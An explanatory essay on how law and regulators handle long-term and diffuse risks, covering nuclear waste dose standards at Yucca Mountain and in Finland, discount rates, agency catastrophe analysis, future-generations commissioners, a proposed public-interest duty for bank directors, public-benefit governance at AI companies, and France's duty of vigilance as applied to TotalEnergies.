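In 2001 the EPA limited the radiation dose that a member of the public could receive from the closed repository to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem. The Department of Energy also had to estimate later doses, but no limit applied to them. The EPA explained in *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) that it stopped at 10,000 years mainly because predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

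The 10,000-year cut-off could leave out the most dangerous period, because if the containers last well beyond it, the highest doses may come several hundred thousand years from now. The National Academy of Sciences had pointed this out in a 1995 report that Congress required. It found no scientific basis for the cut-off and advised the EPA to apply the limit at the time of greatest risk, as long as the geology remained stable enough to model. It expected that stability to last about a million years.

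Congress had also required the EPA's standard to be "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings. Nevada and an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), sued, and in July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the cut-off because it conflicted with the Academy's advice. The court did not rule that people in the distant future have a right to protection or that 15 millirem was too high. The cut-off might well have survived if the statute had not tied the standard to the Academy's findings.

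The EPA then proposed a limit of 350 millirem a year from 10,000 to one million years after closure. It chose this figure so that people near Yucca Mountain would receive no more radiation in total than people in Colorado already receive from nature. Many people objected that the figure was far above any earlier limit, and the EPA dropped it. The final standard of 2008 keeps the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and allows 100 millirem a year from then until one million years. By the EPA's conversion factor, a person's yearly risk of fatal cancer would be about 1 in 116,000 at 15 millirem and about 1 in 17,000 at 100 millirem.

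Inspectors can't check the radiation dose people will receive 500,000 years from now, so the Department of Energy has to use a computer model to show that the repository complies. Its engineers list everything that could affect the repository, from corrosion to volcanoes. They can leave out any event with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of happening in a given year, and most things that would barely change the result.

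They then run the model many times, each time picking a value for every uncertain quantity, such as the corrosion rate, from a range of plausible values. Each run calculates the yearly dose to an imaginary person who lives as people in the nearby town of Amargosa Valley do today and draws water where the contamination is worst. The mean dose across all the runs must stay within the limit.

The EPA originally proposed to use the median, the middle result, for the later period, because a few extreme runs can pull the mean up far. If 99 runs out of 100 give a dose of 10 millirem and one gives 20,000, the median is 10, which passes easily, but the mean is about 210, which fails. The EPA switched to the mean, as the Academy had recommended, which makes the test much more sensitive to tail risks.

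The EPA also measured how quickly the uncertainty grows. It adjusted a simplified model of the site to give a mean dose of 15 millirem at 10,000 years, then ran the model forward to the time of the highest dose. The spread between low and high estimates grew about a hundredfold. The NRC must therefore examine both the mean and the data and assumptions behind it, and look for a "reasonable expectation" of safety rather than proof.

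This uncertainty was also the EPA's main reason for the higher limit after 10,000 years, but it is a weak one. Being less sure of the estimated dose does not make a larger dose acceptable, and it could equally justify a stricter limit as a margin of safety. The EPA's better argument was that radiation authorities around the world accept 100 millirem a year as a limit for the public today. But that limit is meant to cover a person's combined exposure from many sources, and the repository would be only one.

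The EPA had good practical reasons to stop at a million years. A fault near the site moves by about 0.02 millimetres a year, which adds up to 20 centimetres in 10,000 years but 20 metres in a million, so a model of today's mountain becomes less reliable over time. A fixed end also prevents endless argument over when the highest dose will come.

### Why Yucca Mountain never opened

Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, but Congress overrode the veto, and the Department of Energy applied for a licence in June 2008. Nevada strongly opposed the project, citing water seeping through the rock, earthquakes and volcanoes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal*. In 2010, when Harry Reid of Nevada was Senate majority leader, the Obama administration cited the state's continued opposition, moved to withdraw the application and closed the office in charge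 of the repository.

In August 2013 the appeals court ordered the NRC to resume its review. By 2015 the NRC's staff had found that the repository could meet the safety requirements for a million years, although the department still lacked some of the land and water rights it needed. About 300 objections to the licence remain unresolved, and Congress has not provided the money to resolve them. In May 2025 the NRC spent $292 on the case and had $209,094 left, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Waste Fund Expenditures* (2025).

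More than 99,000 tons of spent fuel from power plants sits at 75 sites in 33 states. Hill Heat reports that the government has paid utilities $12.2 billion in damages for failing to collect it and may owe up to $44 billion more. Another ruling in 2013 stopped the government from charging the fee while it had no plan for the waste, but the fund still holds $51 billion. The damages come from a separate account that needs no yearly vote in Congress, so legislators can put off a decision without finding the money for the delay. Storage at the plants is also safe enough for now that nothing forces them to act.

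Yucca Mountain is still the only site the government may legally consider for permanent disposal (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Trump administration wants to store waste in willing states instead, according to Northey and Camacho (2026, *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*). In August 2026, Nevada's senators announced a bill to rule the mountain out permanently (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*). By September, six states had agreed to explore hosting "innovation campuses", which could combine fuel production, fuel recycling and waste disposal.

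### Finland's repository

Finland left responsibility for nuclear waste with the companies that produce it. Its two nuclear utilities own Posiva, which built a repository on the island of Olkiluoto. On 22 October 2026 Posiva announced that the government had granted it an operating licence, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). Posiva will seal the spent fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

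The repository is not yet in use. Finland's nuclear regulator still has to inspect it, and Posiva has given no starting date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva expects to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of used fuel by the 2120s and then close the tunnels, after which the state will take over responsibility. Posiva must submit a new safety assessment within ten years, so the regulator can still correct mistakes while the tunnels are open.

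Finland also requires its models to predict less. Its regulator applies a dose limit for at least several thousand years. After that, it limits how much radioactivity may escape from the repository, so nobody has to guess how people will live in the distant future.

Local consent probably mattered more than the safety standard, since regulators in both countries reached favourable technical findings. Finnish law gave the host municipality a veto. Eurajoki, which already had two reactors and the jobs they provided, voted to accept the repository in 2000. Nevada had no nuclear power plants, and Congress imposed the site on it. This compares only two countries, and Finland has far less waste to bury, but US policy has since moved towards seeking consent too.

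### How much a distant loss counts today

A dose limit protects people at a fixed level, whatever the cost. Most major US regulations must also pass a cost-benefit analysis, which requires agencies to compare distant harms with present costs. They do this by discounting:

PV = L/(1+r)^t

PV is the present value of a loss L that will occur in t years, and r is the yearly discount rate. The rate makes an enormous difference over a century, whether agencies apply it to money or to lives:

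| Discount rate | Present value of losing $1 trillion in 100 years | Deaths in 100 years that count as much as one today |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | $1.2 billion | 868 |
| 3 per cent | $52 billion | 19 |
| 2 per cent | $138 billion | 7 |

Over longer periods, even a low discount rate reduces the present value of a loss to almost nothing. At 2 per cent, a $1 trillion loss 1,000 years from now is valued at about $2,500 today. An analysis of Yucca Mountain on this basis would have given almost no weight to harm to nearly everyone the repository was supposed to protect.

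The most common argument for discounting is that money can earn a return, so a government should not spend a large sum to prevent a future loss if a much smaller sum invested now would pay for it. The argument holds only if someone invests the money, keeps it safe for the whole period and can repair the harm with it. The Nuclear Waste Fund has earned more from interest than from fees, but the waste is still at the power plants.

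Economists often divide the discount rate into parts with a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If future people will be richer, an extra dollar will do them less good. This is a fair reason to discount ordinary losses, but a catastrophe could leave people poorer. Then g would be negative, and the formula could give their losses more weight than ours.

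The remaining term, δ, reduces the value of future welfare simply because it comes later. Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and a person's date of birth seems a poor reason to count their life for less. A small δ may still be reasonable because humanity might not survive to suffer the loss. Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent for this reason in his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, and his overall discount rate was about 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, who relied more on market returns, used about 5.5 per cent. A loss a century away counts about 50 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's.

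Refusing to discount lives also causes problems. Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin showed in 1983 that if a government discounts money but not lives, it can always do better by postponing a life-saving programme. The money would earn interest and save more people later, so the government would never start. A rate of zero could also require enormous sacrifices from people alive today, because so many people may live after them.

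Uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a low one for distant harms. Suppose that 1 per cent and 7 per cent are equally likely to be correct. A loss of $1 trillion a century from now is then worth either $370 billion or $1.2 billion today, and the average is about $185 billion. A single rate of 1.7 per cent would give the same answer, well below the 4 per cent midpoint of the two rates. The economist Martin Weitzman developed this argument. It is especially useful because regulators can accept it without first settling the ethics.

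The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies which discount rates to use in Circular A-4. The 2003 version set rates of 7 per cent, based on returns to private investment, and 3 per cent, based on government bonds. It allowed agencies to add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affected future generations. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with 2 per cent, falling further for very distant effects. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to restore the 2003 version. For a loss a century away, raising the rate from 2 to 3 per cent cuts the present value by more than 60 per cent, and raising it to 7 per cent cuts it by 99 per cent. In May 2025 OMB told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute required it.

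### When agencies may assume that nothing will go wrong

Discounting matters only if an agency counts the catastrophe. US courts give agencies considerable freedom to leave it out, and the leading case, *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), also concerned nuclear waste. The NRC had to consider the environmental effects of each power plant it licensed, including those of its waste. To avoid repeating the analysis for every plant, it told its licensing boards to assume that waste in permanent storage would release nothing into the environment, although nobody had yet built a permanent repository for such waste.

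The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the NRC's assumption that stored waste would release nothing. The NRC had considered and disclosed the uncertainty, and had used the assumption only in licensing individual plants. It had also overestimated some other releases, which partly made up for assuming none from storage. The Court held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

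In general, a court may make an agency study a remote catastrophe but will rarely tell it what to conclude. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not rely on a waste repository becoming available "when necessary", because it had not examined what would happen if nobody ever built one. The NRC did the analysis and continued licensing. Courts have disagreed about whether the NRC may leave terrorist attacks out of its environmental reviews: one appeals court ruled against it in 2006 and another ruled for it in 2009. In 2025 the Supreme Court called for still more deference to agencies in environmental reviews.

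*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an essay for the Institute for Law and AI, argues that agencies neglect catastrophic risks and proposes three remedies. An amendment to Circular A-4 would set out how agencies should analyse these risks. Non-binding principles would encourage agencies to keep a register of them and not dismiss one merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. An executive order would require yearly reports estimating each risk's likelihood and severity. In December 2022, Congress passed a law with a similar aim, which requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

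Phillips-Robins mainly argues that agencies should put probabilities even on very uncertain catastrophes. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think such probabilities are misleading and that we can discuss these events only through stories. Phillips-Robins replies that every choice a policymaker makes, including doing nothing, is implicitly a bet on how likely the disaster is. People who say they cannot estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway still take the train, so they must think an attack is very unlikely. Phillips-Robins also rejects the precautionary principle, partly because of Sunstein's objection to its strong form.

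This reply is only partly convincing. A person who takes the train shows that they think the risk is below some level, but not exactly what they think it is. An agency can often manage with such a limit, though. If a rule costs $1 billion a year and would help prevent a $10 trillion loss, it is worth the cost as long as it reduces the yearly probability of that loss by at least 1 in 10,000. Experts can then argue about whether it does, which is easier than agreeing on an exact probability.

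Phillips-Robins does not want agencies to rely on the numbers alone, partly because extreme events may be much more common than standard models imply. Between 1871 and 2021, the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, rose by as much as 50.3 per cent in a month. If its monthly changes had followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, the largest rise would have been about 16 per cent.

The same problem affects estimates of global warming. The UN's climate panel gives a 90 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by two to five degrees. This leaves about a 5 per cent chance of more than five degrees. Under a normal distribution, warming above six degrees would be very unlikely, but if extremes are more common, the chance of warming above ten degrees could exceed 1 per cent. Weitzman showed that under some assumptions the expected loss becomes infinite,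 which would justify spending nearly all of a country's income on prevention. An analyst can avoid this result by capping the loss at the value of human survival, but the answer depends heavily on the cap.

Another problem with putting a price on human extinction is that anyone who suggests a new way for the world to end could use that price to justify an expensive rule. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the loss from extinction at $600 trillion or more, which makes even a one-in-a-million chance of it an expected loss of at least $600 million. Phillips-Robins replies that when a claim is extraordinary, we should usually doubt the estimate behind it. It is plausible that a policy will save ten lives, but if an analysis finds that it will save billions, the analysis may contain a mistake.

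The essay therefore recommends that agencies add a convincing verbal explanation whenever a calculation depends on very small probabilities of very large losses. This check is sensible, but it doesn't determine what an agency should do when the explanation and the calculation support different conclusions. It may also give more weight to dangers that are easy to picture, such as an engineered pandemic, than to slow ones.

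### Giving future people a representative

Even with better analysis, future people have no one to complain on their behalf. Some countries have created an office to do this. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies in Wales to set long-term objectives and take all reasonable steps to meet them. It also created a commissioner who advises these bodies, reviews their conduct and publishes recommendations, but cannot cancel a decision or fine anyone. A public body must follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to meet its objectives, and it must publish its response.

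The office may still influence decisions. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a planned motorway around Newport. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the scheme, although the inspector who led the public inquiry had recommended it. Drakeford cited the cost and the damage it would do to wetlands. Howe's objections probably helped make the long-term case against the road, but the cost alone might have stopped it.

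Hungary gave its parliamentary commissioner for future generations stronger powers. From 2008 the commissioner could investigate complaints, demand an end to unlawful environmental damage and take part in court cases. A new constitution and a law passed in 2011 made the commissioner a deputy to the general ombudsman, with fewer staff and much less power to act independently. Israel had already let a similar commission lapse in 2006. Future people cannot vote to defend such an office, so a government that finds it inconvenient can weaken it with little political risk.

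A separate office can also make it easier for the rest of government to treat the future as somebody else's job. Constitutional promises have not solved this problem either. In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2021), Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler counted 81 constitutions out of 196 that mentioned future generations, but only about 32 of these impose a duty. To have much effect, such a duty has to bind every public authority, and someone alive today has to be able to enforce it. The Welsh Act binds most major public bodies, but enforcement is weak. In 2019 a judge refused to allow a challenge to a school closure under the Act, saying its duties were too general for a court to enforce in this way.

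## Financial crises and a proposed duty of managers to the public

A financial crisis harms many people who never dealt with the firms that caused it. After the US investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, panic spread to other firms and then to the wider economy, and millions of people lost their jobs or homes. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the cost to the United States at more than $15.5 trillion, which is more than the country's output in a year.

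In finance, systemic risk is the risk that the whole system fails in this way. The harm is diffuse. It arrives within years rather than generations, but nobody can predict which firm will fail first or how far the losses will spread.

In *Misalignment*, Schwarcz (2016) proposes placing a preventive duty on the people who run the largest financial firms, whereas the ozone treaty and the US law on nuclear waste placed their main duties on governments. Schwarcz is a law professor at Duke University who used to practise bankruptcy law.

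### How sound decisions led to a crisis

In the early 2000s, US lenders made more and more subprime home loans (loans to people with weak credit records) and sold them to investment banks. The banks pooled thousands of loans and issued securities that paid investors from the borrowers' repayments. Investors with the first claim on those repayments would lose money only if a great many borrowers defaulted, so rating agencies gave their securities the top rating, AAA.

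Each decision looked reasonable to the firm that made it. The lender had sold the loan and no longer bore much of the risk. A pension fund could buy a top-rated security that paid a little more than a government bond. Banks kept some of the securities and financed them with cheap short-term loans, which their creditors had always renewed. House prices had not fallen across the whole country since the 1930s, so defaults in Florida seemed largely unrelated to defaults in Nevada. A bank that stayed out of the market would earn less than its rivals. In July 2007, Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, described the same pressure in the market for takeover loans, saying that his bank had to keep dancing while the music played.

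House prices then fell almost everywhere at once, and firms that had bought similar assets lost money together. Their attempts to protect themselves increased the losses. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, $95 billion of debt and $5 billion of its own capital, and wants to keep its assets at no more than 20 times its capital. If it loses $1 billion, its capital falls to $4 billion and it can hold only $80 billion of assets, so it has to sell $19 billion. This is prudent for one bank, but if every bank sells, prices fall, and they all lose more and have to sell again.

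Regulators missed this because they mostly checked banks one at a time. A US bank needed about $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated mortgage securities. The bank could meet that requirement while holding the same securities as all its competitors. Schwarcz notes that the rules were also designed for an economy in which banks supplied most of the funding, although by 2008 most of it came through other channels.

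### What governments added, and why Schwarcz wants more

After the crisis, governments raised capital requirements, with an extra surcharge for the biggest banks. The Federal Reserve began yearly stress tests, which estimate whether each large bank would have enough capital left after a hypothetical severe recession. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought the largest US banks under stricter supervision and let a council of regulators designate other firms as systemically important. Designated firms must write "living wills", which are plans for winding themselves up with little damage to others.

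By 2020 the largest US banks had more than twice as much capital, relative to their risks, as in early 2009. Designation has worked less well. The council designated four firms that were not banks, including the insurers AIG and MetLife, but by the end of 2018 either a court or the council itself had reversed every designation. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of that size in 2018, but the government considered the failure dangerous enough to the financial system that it guaranteed all the bank's deposits.

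Schwarcz's more basic objection is that investors may favour a venture that is dangerous for everyone else, because they receive all the profit and bear only part of the loss. Many of the new rules try to make managers serve investors better, for example by tying pay to long-term results. Others require firms to issue bonds that turn into shares if the firm weakens, so that bondholders will watch for excessive risk. Both kinds of rule assume that investors oppose dangerous ventures.

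Suppose a bank is considering a venture with a 95 per cent chance of earning $1 billion. If the venture fails, the bank fails too, which costs shareholders $5 billion and the public another $30 billion.

| Outcome | Probability | Shareholders | Rest of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 95 per cent | +$1 billion | 0 |
| Failure | 5 per cent | −$5 billion | −$30 billion |
| Expected value | | +$0.70 billion | −$1.50 billion |

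The venture is worth $0.70 billion to shareholders and −$0.80 billion to society as a whole, so a manager loyal to shareholders proceeds. Shareholders gain on average if the chance of failure is below about 17 per cent, but society gains only if it is below about 3 per cent. Rules that align managers more closely with shareholders do not prevent ventures whose chance of failure lies between those two figures.

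Dodd-Frank also limits government rescues, on the theory that firms gamble because they expect to be rescued. Schwarcz, in *Controlling Systemic Risk Through Corporate Governance*, finds little evidence for this theory. The example shows that firms can have reason to gamble without that expectation, since the shareholders want the venture even though nobody rescues them.

He accepts that capital rules help, but they protect firms individually and can push lending towards firms with lighter regulation. Rule-makers also have to understand a financial system that keeps changing. Managers who propose a new kind of transaction must learn about it anyway, so a duty on them could take effect before regulators catch up. Lawsuits after a crisis also help little, because negligence law covers only foreseeable harm. The owner of a restaurant that closes in a recession has no realistic claim against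 a banker who sold risky securities years earlier.

### The public governance duty

Company directors in the United States owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If they breach these duties, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf. Judges apply the business judgment rule, which generally protects directors who acted in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if their decision turned out badly. Dodd-Frank requires large financial firms to have a risk committee, but the Federal Reserve's regulations only require it to oversee risks to the firm. According to Schwarcz, a committee member who voted to protect the public at the shareholders' expense might even breach their existing duties.

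He therefore proposes a "public governance duty" and supplies a model statute. It would bind the directors, or equally senior managers, of financial firms that the government has designated as systemically important. The duty would apply only to a venture that could reasonably cause the firm to fail, either alone or together with other dangers that the director knows or should know about. Before approving one, a director would have to weigh its benefits against its costs, including harm to the public. Directors could do this using their ordinary judgement or with a formula:

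B = pY − (1 − p)W

C = (1 − p) × F × Z

B is the expected benefit to investors. It depends on the chance of success p, the gain from success Y and the loss from failure W. C is the expected cost to the public. It depends on the chance F that the venture's failure would cause the firm to collapse, and on the cost Z of that collapse to everyone else. The venture passes if B is considerably larger than C. This margin of safety is Schwarcz's version of the weak precautionary principle.

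In the example above, F is 100 per cent, B is $0.70 billion and C is $1.50 billion, so the directors should refuse. Schwarcz's own example is a smaller venture with an 80 per cent chance of earning $50 million and a 20 per cent chance of losing $20 million, which gives it an expected value of $36 million to investors. If the venture fails, the firm has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing. If a collapse would cost the public $500 million, the expected public cost is $10 million and the directors may proceed. If it would cost $1.5 billion, the expected cost is $30 million and the margin is probably too thin to proceed.

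A government agency would enforce the duty and could go to court to stop a venture. Directors would have to report violations they knew about, and employees who reported violations would be protected against dismissal. Private citizens could also sue in the agency's name, as they already can over fraud against the US government. They would receive 15 to 30 per cent of the proceeds if the agency took over the case, and all of the proceeds if it declined. A director who breached the duty would owe up to $250,000 per venture and would have to pay at least a tenth of this personally, without insurance.

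To protect directors from hindsight, the model statute requires a venture to be judged by what they could have known when they approved it. Directors also keep the protection of the business judgment rule if they used "at least slight care" or followed the formula in good faith. A director who made an honest calculation would not be liable just because an unlikely failure happened.

### Would the duty work?

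Schwarcz, in *Regulating Corporate Governance in the Public Interest*, answers the objection that managers cannot estimate the cost of a systemic loss by giving that task to the government. The government would set this figure, Z, when it designates the firm and update it from time to time. He suggests basing it on the likely cost of a rescue or on the losses of the firm's immediate trading partners. Managers should estimate their own venture's chances and profits, because they know it best.

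This is a sensible division of labour, but the result would depend largely on the government's figure. If Z were the whole cost of the 2008 crisis, Schwarcz's small venture would have an expected public cost of $310 billion. He rejects that figure because no single firm's failure is likely to cause a whole crisis. But the cost of a rescue may be far too low a value for Z. The US government eventually recovered more than it had invested in banks during the crisis, so the final cost of those rescues is almost no indication of the harm to the public.

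Managers could also skew their own estimates. If the directors in the $30 billion example persuaded themselves that the bank had a 90 per cent chance of surviving the venture's failure, the expected public cost would fall to $0.15 billion and the venture would pass easily. An outsider would find that estimate hard to disprove.

Critics could also say that courts have no standard for judging such decisions. Schwarcz answers that judges often decide whether someone was grossly negligent, and here they would mainly check whether the directors had followed a reasonable process. Judges could probably do this, but it makes the duty weak. Directors who use their ordinary judgement need not write anything down, and slight care is enough to protect them. They could discuss the $30 billion loss briefly, approve the venture anyway and probably escape liability. Schwarcz recalls from his time as a director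 that colleagues pressed one another to favour profit. Making the formula compulsory would reduce the influence of that pressure.

There may also be no one able to enforce a duty owed to everyone. Shareholders have no reason to sue over a risk that benefits them, so Schwarcz relies on the agency, whistleblowers and private citizens. The duty he proposes is much narrower than a general duty to society, which makes it more definite than the Welsh duties that a judge found too general to enforce. But the penalties look too small. A citizen whose case the agency took over would receive at most $75,000 per director, which may not justify taking on a large bank's lawyers. A director with a bonus of several million dollars might risk only $25,000 of their own money. The agency's power to stop a venture matters more, but the agency can use it only if someone inside the firm speaks up in time.

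The duty's most serious weakness is that it applies to each firm separately, as do the rules Schwarcz criticises. His formula assumes that a venture can harm the public only by bringing down the firm, and he concedes that this may miss the danger of many firms holding similar investments. That danger was central to the 2008 crisis. A director who applied the formula to top-rated mortgage securities in 2005 would have entered a tiny chance of failure and approved the purchase. The duty seems better suited to preventing a reckless bet by one giant firm than a mistake shared by a whole industry.

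Congress has not enacted the proposed duty. Schwarcz suggested to Federal Reserve staff in 2015 that they could tell risk committees to consider harm to the public, possibly without a new statute. The closest precedent he found is an Icelandic law that appears to require some financial firms to operate in the interests of both their shareholders and the national economy.

### Public-benefit structures at AI companies

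Schwarcz limits his proposal to finance, but two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have chosen a company structure with a similar aim, the public benefit corporation. In Delaware, where most large US companies register, directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

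This gives directors more freedom than obligation. The statute doesn't set weights for the interests directors must balance, and courts defer to the directors' choice. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce the balance. Directors of a public benefit corporation could lawfully refuse the venture with the $30 billion downside, but they could probably also approve it.

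The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how companies shed their social commitments under market pressure. In their account, a shareholder may prefer a responsible company but still sell to a bidder who plans to run it less responsibly, because one small holding will not change the outcome of the bid. Boards that want to keep control therefore pursue profit before a bidder appears.

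*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies protected themselves against shareholders' profit motive but gave employees and suppliers the same motive by paying them in shares. It calls these people and firms "superstakeholders" because they hold shares and the company cannot operate without them. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had full legal authority to do this, but employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with money and computing power and offered them all jobs. Their departure might have destroyed the company. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

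This is good evidence of how much power employees and suppliers had but weaker evidence of their motives, as the chapter partly acknowledges by calling its account speculative. Employees had a lot of money at stake, since a share sale then under way valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier that year. But they may also have trusted Altman or resented a dismissal that the board barely explained.

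When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation in which a non-profit foundation held about 26 per cent and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions, and a foundation committee can halt a model's release.

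As written, these terms are stricter than Schwarcz's duty because profit does not count at all in a safety decision. They also give public officials grounds to intervene, which officials lack with ordinary public benefit corporations. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and employees and Microsoft could still pressure it as they had in 2023.

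Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the special share that gives them their votes. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the arrangements in the company's filing for a stock-market listing planned for November 2026. The trust elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding 50.1 per cent of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must agree to that director's appointment or removal. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust cannot decide everyday matters and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

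Investors who buy shares in Anthropic's listing will have little power to push the company towards profit. Its filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so much depends on what they want. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which may weaken their interest in profit, but the promise does not bind their successors or the staff.

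Nobody outside the company has a clear right to make the trustees do their job. Anthropic's legal advisers said in 2023 that the company and some long-standing shareholders could sue them. Shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they would have little reason to sue trustees for allowing something dangerous but profitable. Competition also limits the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will pace its development of frontier models only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, which would put it in much the same position as Prince's bank in 2007.

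Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that society should not trust companies to govern themselves in this way. His examples include tobacco, asbestos and opioids, whose sellers paid out profits to shareholders but never fully compensated for the damage. He wants governments to regulate AI, at first by holding companies liable for harm no matter how careful they were.

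He also recommends that directors learn how their company makes money from AI and see the systems at work. A specialist committee should oversee the resulting legal and social risks, because audit committees are already busy with the accounts. Strine illustrates the danger of a passive board with Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron protected itself against a fall in its own share price through separate entities that it had funded almost entirely with its own shares. The protection therefore lost value as the share price fell, which a director could have discovered by asking how it worked.

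Such a committee would help directors see a danger, but they would still need a reason to put the public ahead of profit. Schwarcz's duty could supply one, though a legislature would have to change when it applies. A bank endangers the public mainly by failing, whereas an AI company could release a harmful model and stay solvent, so the duty would have to cover any release that could cause a catastrophe. Somebody would also have to set Z. Financial regulators can start from past rescues and bank failures, but there is no similar record for a loss of control over AI.

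## Climate change and the French duty of vigilance

Since 2017, French law has required the country's largest companies to look for serious risks to people and the environment, publish a plan for dealing with them, and carry out the plan. This preventive duty, called the duty of vigilance, concerns harm to the public rather than to shareholders, like the duty Schwarcz proposes for bank directors. On 25 June 2026, the Paris Court of Justice (2026) ruled that the plan of TotalEnergies, a French oil and gas company, must cover the emissions of customers who burn its products. According to the law firm Debevoise's commentary *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), no court had previously ruled on how the law applies to climate change.

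Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, and much of it stays there for centuries, so the harm is diffuse and long-term. In 2024 TotalEnergies' operations and products released about 376 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, equal to roughly 1 per cent of the 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the world's energy use. That is a very large amount for one company, but nobody whose house floods could trace the damage to those emissions. Scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, so the risk is not very abstract, but it is much harder to decide how much of the necessary reduction each company should make.

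### A law that followed a factory collapse

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than a thousand people. It housed workshops that made clothes for international brands, which neither owned the workshops nor employed the workers. The UN and the OECD had already asked multinationals, in voluntary guidelines, to look for and prevent harm in their supply chains. The French parliament made this a legal duty.

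The law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, for two years in a row, counting their subsidiaries. Each must publish a vigilance plan that contains:

- a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks;
- procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries and established suppliers and subcontractors;
- suitable measures to reduce the risks or prevent serious harm;
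- an alert system, designed with trade unions, for reporting risks; and
- a system for monitoring whether the measures work.

No agency approves the plans, but anyone with a legal interest in the matter can send the company a formal notice to comply. If the company does not comply within three months, a court can order it to do so and impose a penalty for each day of delay. The claimant must show that the plan is missing or inadequate, or that the company has not carried it out, but does not have to show that anyone has been hurt. A separate provision allows victims to claim damages if a breach has harmed them.

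Parliament also wanted fines of up to €10 million for companies that broke the law. In March 2017 the Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, struck out the fines because terms such as "human rights" were too vague to support a punishment, but it kept the duty. Separating the duty from the fines is useful when legislators cannot describe a risk precisely. It is unfair to punish a company for failing to guess what a vague law means, but a court can fairly tell the company what its plan lacks and give it time to fix the plan.

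The five elements also make the duty easier to enforce than the Welsh duties to future generations, because a judge can check whether a plan contains a risk map. Enforcement has still been slow. The first decision on the merits of any plan came only in late 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (2026).

### Whether the law covers climate change

TotalEnergies' first vigilance plan, published in March 2018, left out climate change. Several associations and local authorities complained that October, and the next plan included emissions from the company's own operations. The claimants wanted it to include customers' emissions as well, and sued in January 2020.

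The courts then spent years deciding who could sue. In 2023 a pre-trial judge rejected the case, partly because the alleged damage affected the whole world rather than the claimants' territory specifically, according to Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy*. This problem is common with diffuse harm, because requiring claimants to have a special interest can leave nobody able to sue over harm that affects everyone. In 2024 an appeal court allowed four associations to continue because protecting the environment was part of their stated purpose. It also admitted the City of Paris, which had shown that it was especially vulnerable to climate change, but excluded the other local authorities.

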